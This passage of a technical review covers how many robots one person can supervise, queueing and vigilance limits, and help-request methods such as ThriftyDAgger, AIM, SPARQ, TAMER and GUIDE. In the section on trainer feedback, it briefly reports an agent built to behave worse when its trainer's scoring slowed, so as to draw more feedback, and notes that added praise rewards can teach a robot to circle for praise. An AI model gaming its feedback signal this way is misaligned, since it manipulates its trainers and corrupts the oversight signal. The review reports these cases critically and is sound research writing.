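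Olsen and Wood then tested their formula by having people race, eight at a time, for prize money. Each person had 18 simulated robots to search a maze. On average, a person kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles. With the second type, the average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula was correct, activity time divided by fan-out should have been the same for each type. In the denser mazes, it was the same to within about 10%.

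The agreement broke down when Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. With faster robots, the number a person could keep moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the apparent effort of each interaction fell by more than a quarter. They attribute this to a person with more robots spending longer checking which one needs help and remembering what it was doing. Interaction time therefore grows with the number of robots, so using the time measured with one robot overestimates how many a person can supervise.

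People can also do better than the model predicts. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would complete a search with three simulated robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less capable robots, people finished much sooner than predicted because they stationed the robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them. The model assumes that the robots work independently, so it did not account for this cooperation.

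### Why robots have to wait

With 21 robots, the supervisor in our example can keep up only if each robot asks for help at the moment the previous one is finished. Real requests bunch together. To see how much this matters, suppose that each robot's requests come at random, 10 minutes after its last help on average, and that the help takes 30 seconds on average but also varies at random. For N robots, the share of time in which the supervisor has nothing to do is

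p₀ = 1 / Σₖ [N! / (N − k)!] × 0.05ᵏ

where k runs from 0 to N and 0.05 is 30 seconds divided by 10 minutes. With ten robots, p₀ is 0.538, so the supervisor is busy 46.2% of the time and finishes a job every 65 seconds. Each of the ten robots therefore gets help once every 649 seconds. It spends 600 of those running and 30 getting help, which leaves an average wait of 19 seconds before help begins. The same calculation for twenty robots gives 83 seconds.

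These figures assume that the supervisor understands each scene immediately. If the supervisor needs another 20 seconds to work out where the robot is and what has gone wrong, each request takes 50 seconds of the supervisor's time. That lowers the fan-out from 21 to 13 and lengthens the waits by much more than the extra 20 seconds. The table includes those 20 seconds in the wait because the robot gets no help during that time.

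| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help begins | The same, with 20 seconds to regain awareness | Average wait if all the robots stop at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24% | 7 s | 39 s | 60 s |
| 10 | 46% | 19 s | 86 s | 135 s |
| 15 | 67% | 42 s | 190 s | 210 s |
| 20 | 84% | 83 s | 380 s | 285 s |

(The second and last columns of figures, like the share of busy time, use 30 seconds per request.)

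Twenty robots still get more done than ten, with an average of about 17 running at any moment compared with 9. Whether that justifies an 83-second wait depends on where the robot is standing. It may if the robot is parked beside a wall, but a robot blocking a crowded pavement for that long is a nuisance, and one stopped on a level crossing needs help much sooner.

The last column covers *correlated* failures, in which one cause, such as a lost network connection or a street closed for a parade, stops many robots at once. The tenth robot in the queue then waits four and a half minutes, even if robots rarely fail on ordinary days. Staffing for the average number of requests does not prevent this delay.

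In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through road works remotely. Between one and four cars asked for help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through, which for four cars is 30 seconds each. The software could handle seven requests, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four was already highly demanding. They concluded that one person can handle several requests at once, but with worse performance. The conditions were fairly easy, with no transmission delay and every request coming from the same road works or their mirror image.

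### Problems that nobody notices

The queue calculation assumes that the supervisor always knows which robots are waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that this was the less realistic assumption. Twelve people, most of them with military and flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on strike missions. During two half-hour sessions, they had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Queueing caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and problems the supervisor had not noticed caused an average of 264 seconds.

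Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 30 seconds would reduce the capacity in our example from 21 robots to 11. With the waits from the experiment, the estimated capacity was between 36% and 67% lower than the original formula gave. The adjustment overcorrects a little for queues, because while one robot queues, the supervisor is helping another, and the formula has already counted that time. It is more accurate for waits caused by unnoticed problems, which made up most of the waiting, because the supervisor was doing nothing during them.

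The four versions of the software gave different amounts of automated help, and more help was not always better. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Its estimated capacity still fell by 36%, because operators missed problems that the automation did not cover. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing, and long queues built up late in the session. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is uncertain. There is better evidence that unnoticed problems matter, because they caused the most delay in both the easier and the harder sessions.

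Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in our queue can supervise 15 robots rather than 21, not counting the time needed to regain awareness. In simulations of several operators sharing a fleet, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise found signs that people may be more effective with some capacity to spare.

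### Watching several vehicles

More recent work has separated watching from helping. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven or nine simulated cars driving around Coventry. When participants thought a car needed help, they passed it to someone else and went back to watching. They understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven.

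The evidence on nine cars is less clear. The paper's abstract describes nine as a temporary surge that people could handle without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release on the same study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports a considerable drop. With 24 participants, a real drop might not reach statistical significance, so the study is a poor basis for giving one person nine cars throughout a shift.

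These results are far below the fan-out estimate. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each car had a problem that needed a decision about once every 10 minutes, the same rate as our delivery robot. Participants took 13 seconds to respond on average, and taking that as the interaction time gives a fan-out of 47.

Much of the gap probably comes from stops that were not problems. A car that halts at a traffic light or to let out a passenger needs no help, but the supervisor has to look at it to find that out. The formula does not count this work. Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out.

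Clear requests from the cars helped. Participants sent help 92% of the time when a car asked for it, failing to act on about one request in twelve, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not ask. One person could therefore supervise more vehicles if the vehicles reliably detected their own problems.

An average can also hide differences between people. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots at work, then asked why they had looked from one to the other. Some habits were common and others varied from person to person. Two robots are too few to show how these differences affect how many robots a person can manage.

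Researchers from NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology showed aircraft operators pictures of a possible control screen and similarly concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task, according to an Aerospace America report on their paper. Nobody in that part of the work supervised ten aircraft, so this is evidence about what operators expect.

Some companies are planning for much larger numbers. The review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* mentions commercial models in which one person supervises more than 30 vehicles. If each request takes 30 seconds and the supervisor is to be busy at most 70% of the time, each of 30 vehicles could request help at most once every 21 minutes, and someone or something else would have to monitor them.

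### When requests are rare

Better robots ask for help less often, which can leave a supervisor with too little to do. If our robot ran for 10 hours between requests, the formula would give a fan-out of 1,201. A supervisor with ten such robots would get one request an hour and spend less than 1% of the time helping.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call a *vigilance decrement*. Cummings and Mitchell likewise say that people supervising vehicles can lose track of the situation when they are bored, as well as when they have too much to do.

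An underworked supervisor can spoil the training signal by intervening too often, as well as by missing real failures. With three cars, Bogg and Birrell's participants tended to micromanage, and handed over cars that would have resolved the situation on their own. If those handovers became training data, a method such as RLIF would penalize the car for stopping to let a passenger out.

None of these fleet experiments lasted long enough to measure what happens over a working day. Bogg and Birrell's trials took 15 minutes each, and their cars often had problems. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions took 30 minutes, about when Mackworth's participants began to perform worse. The best fleet size for a 15-minute trial may be too large for the sixth hour of a shift, when people are tired, or too small, if having more to do keeps them alert.

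Giving each person more robots would relieve the boredom but increase the damage from a correlated failure. If 1,201 robots needed help at once and the operator spent 30 seconds on each, the last one would wait 10 hours. Operators could instead do other work between requests. They would not have to watch constantly, but they would take longer to regain awareness of the situation.

### Choosing which robot to help

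When several robots need help, one sensible rule is for the supervisor to start with the robot that would benefit most, which may not be the one in the most trouble. Suppose robot A's situation has a value of 2 if it continues alone and 3 if the supervisor takes over, while robot B's has a value of 6 alone and 9 with help. Under this rule, the supervisor helps B first because that adds 3 in value rather than 1, even though A is in more trouble.

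How long the help takes also matters. Suppose robot A is blocking a pavement, with a penalty of 3 for every second it waits, and needs 60 seconds of help. Robot B has a penalty of 2 per second and needs 20 seconds. Helping A first makes B wait 60 seconds, for a penalty of 120. Helping B first makes A wait 20 seconds, for a penalty of 60. The supervisor should start with B, because it has the higher penalty rate relative to the help time it needs. Other schedulers rank robots by urgency. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that estimates how soon each mobile robot will have to stop.

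All these rules require numbers that somebody has to supply. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, learn them from the operator's own choices. A person first manages four robots, few enough to keep an eye on, and chooses freely which one to control. The method fits a score φ(s) for how useful it would be to take over a robot in situation s, using the model

P(choose robot i) = e^φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^φ(sⱼ)

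With two robots, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one robot scores 2 and three others score 0, the model gives the first a 71% chance of being the operator's choice. Once trained, the model scores every robot in a larger fleet and switches the operator to the one with the highest score.

The comparison between robots is important because a simpler model would treat every robot the operator passed over as not needing help, when it may only have needed help less urgently. In tests with a simulated operator and 12 robots, the comparative model picked the same robot as the operator's true scoring rule 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler model.

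Swamy and colleagues then had 12 people each manage 12 simulated robots in a video-game maze with hazards. The teams scored significantly higher when the model chose which robot the person would drive than when the person chose. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robots were easy to guide rose from 2.9 to 4.5. However, a policy retrained on the driving from the assisted sessions was only slightly better, and chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment therefore supports using this kind of help to run a fleet, but not yet to train one. The approach also assumes that people choose well among four robots. If an operator habitually overlooks one kind of danger, the model will learn to overlook it across the whole fleet.

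Fleet-DAgger is designed for training and running a fleet at the same time, with several supervisors. At every step, it gives each robot a priority and sends any free supervisor to the highest-priority robot that doesn't have one. The supervisor stays for a minimum number of steps to avoid constant switching. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. In the version that Hoque and colleagues recommend, robots that have failed and cannot continue come first, followed by those least certain what to do and then those most at risk of failing. Early in training, the failed robots wait, because supervisors are more useful teaching a few robots than repeatedly rescuing all of them.

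Hoque and colleagues judge such rules by the *return on human effort*:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time)

where M is the number of supervisors, N is the number of robots, and human time is the total time that supervisors spend helping. Suppose that two supervisors and 20 robots complete 300 deliveries with 99 units of help. The return is 0.1 × 300 / 100, or 0.30. A rule that completed 330 deliveries with 149 units of help would score 0.22, so the measure favours the first rule even though it delivers less. Like a count of hands-on steps, it leaves out the time that supervisors spend watching or waiting.

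In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the recommended rule earned up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With one supervisor, robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. In two of the three tasks, adding supervisors improved the results, but 50 did little better than 25. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four and turning a cube in a robotic hand, so the results show more about how to divide supervisors' help among robots than about navigation.

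A good return during training did not guarantee the best-trained robots. When the cube-task robots later worked without human guidance, those trained with the recommended rule completed about 6,000 turns, compared with about 7,400 for those trained with randomly assigned help. In the walking tasks, the recommended rule matched or beat the alternatives.

The supervisors in these simulations were programs that had perfect awareness of every robot and could switch between robots without delay. Hoque and colleagues also ran a test in which two of the researchers supervised four robot arms pushing blocks, and the recommended rule had only a small advantage. One reason they suggest is that people may choose either of two equally good pushes. The robot's uncertainty about which to copy then moves it up the queue for help, although either push would have been fine.

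## Simulations in which a program plays the supervisor

Many claims that robots can learn with less human effort come from experiments in which a program, usually a policy that the researchers trained beforehand, plays the supervisor. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* gives two reasons for using a program: experiments with people take a long time, and their results vary a lot between trials. The program that replaced the human driver in its experiments had been trained for 20 million steps. Such a program never gets bored and gives every method equally good help, so researchers can compare different rules for when a robot should ask for help under the same conditions. The rules differ mainly in what the robot treats as a sign of trouble.

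### Disagreement among copies of the policy

In *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer train several neural networks on the same demonstrations and compare the actions they output. These actions are similar in situations that the demonstrations cover but can differ widely elsewhere. Suppose five copies of our delivery robot's policy output turns of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees in an empty corridor, for a variance of 2. When a marching band appears, they output −20, −5, 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and the variance is 294. Under the *doubt rule*, the robot may act only while the variance is below a threshold.

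EnsembleDAgger adds a *discrepancy rule*, which requires the copies' average action to be close to what the expert would do. Menda and colleagues combined the two rules for safety and wrote that they were "not concerned with minimizing expert queries". The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action at every step, which is easy for a program but exhausting for a person. Other researchers who test EnsembleDAgger as a way to save effort therefore use only the doubt rule to decide when to ask the expert.

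Menda and colleagues tested the two rules separately on a simulated pendulum, setting each to give the learner control in the same share of situations. The doubt rule gave the learner control in situations close to the demonstrations. The discrepancy rule also gave it control in situations where the learner and the expert agreed by chance, some of which were dangerous. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

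However, doubt measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. If our robot's route always passes through a narrow gap between a wall and a kerb, the robot will have many demonstrations there and the copies will agree, but a small error could still put it in the road. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem with bottlenecks. The copies can also disagree when nothing is wrong, as may have happened with the equally good pushes in the Fleet-DAgger test.

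### Novelty and risk under a budget

ThriftyDAgger tries to catch the dangerous bottleneck as well as the unfamiliar scene. It measures novelty by the disagreement among five copies of the policy, and adds an estimate of risk:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_goal(s, a)

where Q_goal is the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal on its own after taking action a, with later success counting slightly less. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Learning to estimate risk requires examples of failure. In the ring-and-peg task, the robot made ten practice runs with its own policy after every 2,000 steps, which costs little in a simulator but could be dangerous on a pavement.

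The supervisor sets a budget that determines the thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the risk threshold is the value that only 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded, and the novelty threshold works the same way. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such a method depends on accurate estimates. If the risk estimate is poor, the robot still asks for help about as often as the budget allows, but at the wrong moments.

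The budget limits how often the supervisor takes over, but not for how long. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's own and the risk has fallen below its median. In the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues set the budget at 1%, and the supervisor took over 84 times in 10,000 steps. Those takeovers lasted about 4,150 steps in total, so the supervisor was in control 42% of the time.

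ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, and removing either the novelty rule or the risk rule reduced this to 49. But without the risk rule, the robot received only about 940 steps of correction, less than a quarter as many as with the full method. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage over other methods may therefore come from having more demonstrations, rather than from asking at better moments. The number of demonstrations does not fully explain the results, because the version without the novelty rule received about 2,560 steps and did no better than the one with 940.

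The supervisor in this test was a person at a keyboard, but the simulation paused until they pressed a key, so slow reactions did no harm.

### Predicting when a supervisor would step in

AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) learns to predict when a human-gated supervisor would take over. It begins with two runs in which the supervisor watches throughout and takes over when necessary. It then uses these runs to train a network Q(s, a) to output a value near +1 if the supervisor would take over when the robot chose action a in state s, and near −1 if not.

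The training labels come from situations in which the expert has driven. The expert's action aₕ gets −1. AIM then works out what the robot's current policy would do in the same situation, and gives that action, aᵣ, a label of +1 if it differs enough from the expert's. The error to minimize is

(Q(s, aₕ) + 1)² + (Q(s, aᵣ) − 1)²

with the second term applying only if ‖aᵣ − aₕ‖² > ε. These signs are the opposite of those in Proxy Value Propagation, where a high value marks an action worth taking.

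Suppose ε is 0.1 and the expert steers at 0.4 with the accelerator at 0.2, on scales from −1 to 1. If the robot would steer at 0.1 with the accelerator at 0.6, the squared difference is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. This is greater than ε, so the robot's action gets a +1 label. After more training, the robot might choose 0.3 and 0.4. The squared difference is then 0.05, which is less than ε, so the +1 label is removed. AIM keeps updating the labels, so the robot should ask for help less often as it learns to drive like the expert.

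As in Proxy Value Propagation, temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier steps, which here lets the robot call for help before it reaches the danger. Removing temporal-difference learning lowered AIM's success rate in the driving test from 0.82 to 0.57.

The threshold for asking is again relative. AIM calculates Q for the robot's current choices in every situation it has driven through, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% exceed. AIM's designers criticize ThriftyDAgger for needing a preset rate of requests, but someone has to choose AIM's 5% too. Because 5% of the remembered situations always lie above the threshold, the robot stops asking only if new situations look safer than that 5%.

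The robot takes back control from the expert when the squared difference between their actions is at most ε. After the first two runs, AIM sets ε to the average difference across the expert's demonstrations. In the example above, the expert would hand back control at 0.05 but keep driving at 0.25.

### Results in MetaDrive and MiniGrid

The researchers tested AIM in MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which a car must reach its destination through heavy traffic without hitting vehicles or obstacles. The car trained on 50 maps and was tested on another 50. They also used MiniGrid, a simpler test in which a robot on a grid must open a series of doors to reach a goal and sees only a seven-by-seven square of cells. Each method trained for at most 2,000 *expert-involved steps*.

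| Method | MetaDrive success | Hands-on steps | All training steps | MiniGrid success | Hands-on steps | All training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 900 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 0.62 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.34 | 200 | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.38 | 2,000 | 5,600 |
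| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.42 | 2,000 | 7,400 |
| AIM | 0.82 | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.63 | 400 | 4,400 |

The expert program succeeded 84% of the time in MetaDrive and 78% in MiniGrid, so AIM nearly matched it in MetaDrive. Each method's figure is an average over five training runs, using the best version of the policy from each run. Picking the best version raises every method's figure, but AIM's lead is much larger than the variation between runs.

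The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is the fairest, because both methods are robot-gated and the researchers counted their steps the same way. AIM did far better in MetaDrive with about the same amount of help, and better in MiniGrid with a fifth as much help. On a short test road, AIM requested help only near a roadblock and some traffic cones after 2,000 steps. By 4,000 steps it had stopped requesting help, while ThriftyDAgger still requested it at the same obstacles.

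### How the accounting changes the result

An expert-involved step is one that the expert watches. Proxy Value Propagation is human-gated, so every step of its training counts. For AIM, the researchers counted only the steps in which the expert was driving. This is reasonable if the supervisor can do something else between calls, but the result depends heavily on that assumption.

If each step lasts a tenth of a second and AIM's takeovers average 50 steps, the 1,900 hands-on steps come from 38 calls. If a supervisor who has been doing something else needs 20 seconds to understand each scene, as in the earlier fleet example, those calls would take up another 7,600 steps' worth of time.

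| What counts as supervision in MetaDrive | AIM | Proxy Value Propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that require attention, if AIM's supervisor is free between calls | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Hands-on steps | 1,900 | 400 |
| Every training step, if somebody must always watch the car | 7,700 | 2,000 |
| As in the top row, plus 20 seconds to regain awareness at each of 38 calls | 9,500 | 2,000 |

The third row would apply to a half-trained car on a real road, where a safety driver could not look away. The last row uses invented figures, but it shows how much the count leaves out. The results give no total for the number of interruptions, and the program could answer each call instantly. The earlier LazyDAgger paper, by Hoque and colleagues, handled this better by reporting how long a switch must take before the method saves effort overall. On three simulated robots, the thresholds were 0, 4.3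 and 7.6 steps.

A person supervising AIM would also have little time for anything else. The expert drove for about a quarter of all training steps, so one person could train at most four cars at once, even if they could switch between them instantly.

The success rates are not directly comparable either. Proxy Value Propagation had used only 400 hands-on steps when its training stopped, and might have continued to improve. The researchers compared the quality of the demonstrations by training new policies on each method's collection with behaviour cloning. For the same number of demonstrations, AIM's and Proxy Value Propagation's were about equally useful. AIM's advantage in the main test therefore seems to come largely from collecting more demonstrations without anyone watching in between. That would reduce the attention a supervisor has to give, but only where the car can safely drive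 unwatched.

The simulated expert also suits AIM unusually well, because during the first two runs it stepped in whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a set amount, the same rule AIM uses to create its labels. A person might let the robot take a different but equally good route, or nervously take control when the robot is doing the right thing. The experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show how well AIM would predict when such a supervisor would step in.

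### Asking when progress stalls

Another approach bases requests for help on whether the robot is improving, rather than on how unfamiliar or risky a situation is. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, which tracks a measure of learning progress such as the average reward per run. The robot asks for help if this measure worsens by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps, provided it has some of its budget left and has waited long enough since its previous request.

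Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program answering its requests for help. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ it succeeded every time, using 13.2% of the budget, about half as much as an arm that asked at every step. But an arm that asked at random moments also succeeded every time, and used 12.6%. They suggest that the task was so easy that help was useful almost whenever it came.

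Asking the supervisor at random times is a valuable comparison. If a rule for choosing when to ask does no better, it reduces the supervisor's work only by asking less often, and its choice of moments adds nothing. The main AIM and ThriftyDAgger comparisons did not include random asking.

In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) apply a similar idea to task progress. A general-purpose model uses camera images and a written instruction to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot calls for help if the estimate falls sharply over 75 steps or shows no upward trend over 225. With suitable settings, the rule separated failed attempts from successful ones with at least 96% balanced accuracy in four simulated arm tasks.

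Li and colleagues then tried the rule on a physical arm, with people supplying the corrections. The arm's success rate without help rose in all four tasks, for example from 65% to 80% when stacking blocks, though each figure comes from only 20 attempts. Their efficiency score still relied partly on hypothetical rescues, because when the arm called for help in the final evaluations, a person judged whether a rescue was possible instead of carrying it out.

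Neither method is ready for use on a pavement. SPARQ's rule depends on how learning is progressing, so it offers no protection if a pedestrian steps out while training is going well. Reward-DAgger queries the supervisor only after something has started to go wrong, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unsuitable where the risks are high. It might also treat waiting for a crowd to pass as a failure, because the robot makes no progress towards the door while it waits.

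### Simulated teachers who fear rare accidents

A simulated supervisor can be imperfect. The one in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives too much weight to rare disasters and more weight to losses than to gains of the same size, as psychologists have found that people do. Standard preference learning instead assumes that people multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results.

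*Cumulative prospect theory* replaces this with a model of how people seem to choose. A probability p counts as

w(p) = e^−(−ln p)^γ

and losses are multiplied by a factor λ. In the more risk-averse of the study's two versions, γ is 0.5 and λ is 3. A 1% chance then counts as about 12%. The model also shrinks large gains and losses by raising their size to the power 0.8.

Suppose the robot can either cut through a crowd or wait for a gap. Cutting through has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of a collision that loses 10, so its average value is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Waiting is worth 0.5 for certain. Cutting through has the higher average, but the risk-averse teacher values it at about −1.3 and waiting at about 0.6, so the teacher chooses to wait.

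A learner that assumes ordinary averaging can fit this choice only by raising the collision penalty in its reward from 10 to at least 49, which would make the robot too cautious where the risk is higher and the teacher's bias is smaller. Accounting for the bias lets the learner keep the penalty at 10.

Tung and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated corridors, doorways and crossings, running each possible action 50 times to see the range of outcomes. When the teacher was risk-averse, the learner that allowed for risk aversion chose better actions. When the teacher averaged the outcomes in the ordinary way, the standard learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

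Each learner did best with the teacher it was designed for. The experiment measures the harm from a wrong assumption about the teacher, but it can't show which assumption fits people who judge robots. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Those tests will need some way to show people the risk, because if an action causes a collision 1% of the time, about 99 out of 100 clips of it will show no collision.

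### When people replace the program

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons with simulated users and then with people. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, they trained an exploring robot to send an alert when it was unlikely to make progress alone and human help was likely to be useful. They compared this with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new area for 10 seconds.

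Jiang and colleagues modelled their simulated users on recordings of 27 novice and experienced operators. Some of the users' help was therefore poor, which made them more realistic than a perfect expert. But every simulated user answered immediately, and each placed waypoints at one typical distance throughout a run.

In simulation, the researchers replayed each of 40 moments from the runs with and without help, under closely matched conditions, which would be impossible with people. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which is good evidence that the help caused the increase.

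Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a physical four-legged robot outdoors. The table gives the change when learned alerts replaced the fixed rule.

| Measure | Simulated novices | Simulated experts | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | +14% | +17% | +14% |
| Area explored per alert | +255% | +154% | +47% |
| Time to recover after an alert | −59% | −59% | −21% |

The simulation correctly predicted which rule would be better and about how much it would increase the area explored. It greatly overestimated how much more the robot would achieve per alert. The improvement in recovery time with people could have been due to chance. The different site and robot may explain some of the gap between the simulation and the results with people, and so may the people themselves, who could be slow to answer an alert or ignore it.

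The participants also had to check objects that the robot had detected, and several said the alerts were most useful when they were focused on this second task. Their average NASA-TLX workload score was 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with the fixed rule and 39.5 with the learned one. The simulated users had no second task, reported no workload and could not get tired, although three ten-minute sessions are too short to show much about fatigue in people either.

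## Experiments in which people score or compare behaviour

A simulated supervisor can give the same action the same score every time. TAMER assumes that people do this too, while COACH assumes that they don't. MacGlashan and colleagues tested these assumptions by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the participant scored the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

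The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third run every dog took the detour, so everyone scored the same first step. People whose dog had previously walked through the green squares gave that step 9.8 on average. The average was −18.3 if the dog had previously taken the detour and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the difference between them and the first group could not.

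People's scores therefore depend on what they expect of the learner, but they do not exactly match the advantage. A dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than before, so its advantage is zero, but people marked it down, perhaps because it had failed to improve. The researchers had also told participants at the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the scores may partly reflect that description. The paper does not give the number of participants.

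In the same paper, a trainer used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five. The trainer was one of the researchers, so ordinary supervisors may not do as well with COACH.

### How long trainers keep scoring

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in several studies of TAMER, people scored often at first and then very little. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this decline could mean either that the learner has improved or that the trainer is tired. The learner cannot distinguish between the two. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, the agent was designed to behave worse whenever its trainer's scoring slowed down, which produced more scores but a worse agent.

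*DQN-TAMER* (2018) points out that people also differ widely in how often they score, and may leave before the learning is finished. In its experiments, earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback stopped. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the best rate of feedback changes during training and depends on the task's difficulty, so asking everyone to score at a fixed rate would not solve the problem.

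Li and colleagues hoped that facial expressions could eventually replace some of the key presses that people use to score behaviour. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 had up to 15 minutes each to train a character in a version of Super Mario, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers discarded the data from 63 people, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or pressed keys at random after getting stuck. The researchers also filmed the trainers, and later built a model that predicted the key presses from their faces. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for people who had been led to believe that their expressions counted, because these people exaggerated their expressions. Exaggerating takes effort, so the signal was not entirely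 passive.

### GUIDE: ten minutes of continuous scoring

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested live scoring on navigation with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm. In Find Treasure, an agent has 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze and sees only the parts it has explored. In Hide-and-Seek, it must catch a scripted opponent that runs away. The agent chooses where to go next and an ordinary planner takes it there, so participants judged its choice of route rather than its steering.

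Participants scored the agent by moving a mouse pointer within a window, without clicking. This produced about two scores a second, or 1,200 per person in ten minutes. GUIDE assumes that each score refers to what the agent was doing one second earlier, and adds it to the game's own reward:

reward = human score + game reward

Adding scores to the reward can teach a robot to go round in circles for praise. The rewards in this game guard against that. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for finding the treasure. A score cannot exceed 1, so even a step with the highest score brings no net reward unless it reaches the treasure.

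While the person is scoring, a neural network learns to predict the scores. After ten minutes the person stops, and the network supplies the scores for another ten minutes of training.

In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human scores, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. After two minutes of scoring, GUIDE's agents in Find Treasure explored more efficiently than the unscored agents, which later caught up on exploration. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was also up to 40 percentage points higher than that of Deep TAMER, which the researchers had adapted to these games.

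GUIDE learned from both the game's reward and the person's scores, while Deep TAMER learned only from the scores, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of continuous scoring. The comparison with the algorithm trained without human scores is better evidence that people helped, because both it and GUIDE received the game's reward.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a detailed reward function that gave the agent credit for exploring until it saw the target and then for getting closer. They treated the results with this reward as an upper limit, which the agents trained by people approached but generally did not reach. In these games, a formula could therefore train the agent without using anybody's attention. GUIDE shows that untrained people can provide a useful signal, but it does not yet show that they can do so for a quality such as politeness, which has no good formula.

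Before the training, participants took six short cognitive tests, which included measuring their reaction time, predicting a ball's movement and mentally rotating shapes. People who did better on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001). The strength of the link is unclear, because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The two tests of fitting and rotating shapes were the best predictors overall, and people with faster reactions got better results in Hide-and-Seek. GUIDE's fixed one-second delay may partly explain the effect of reaction time, because it matches a slow person's scores to the wrong moments.

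### Turning scores into comparisons

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the same 50 people's scores and found that near-identical moments often had very different scores at different times. People may have come to expect more of the agent, as in the dog experiment, rather than scoring carelessly.

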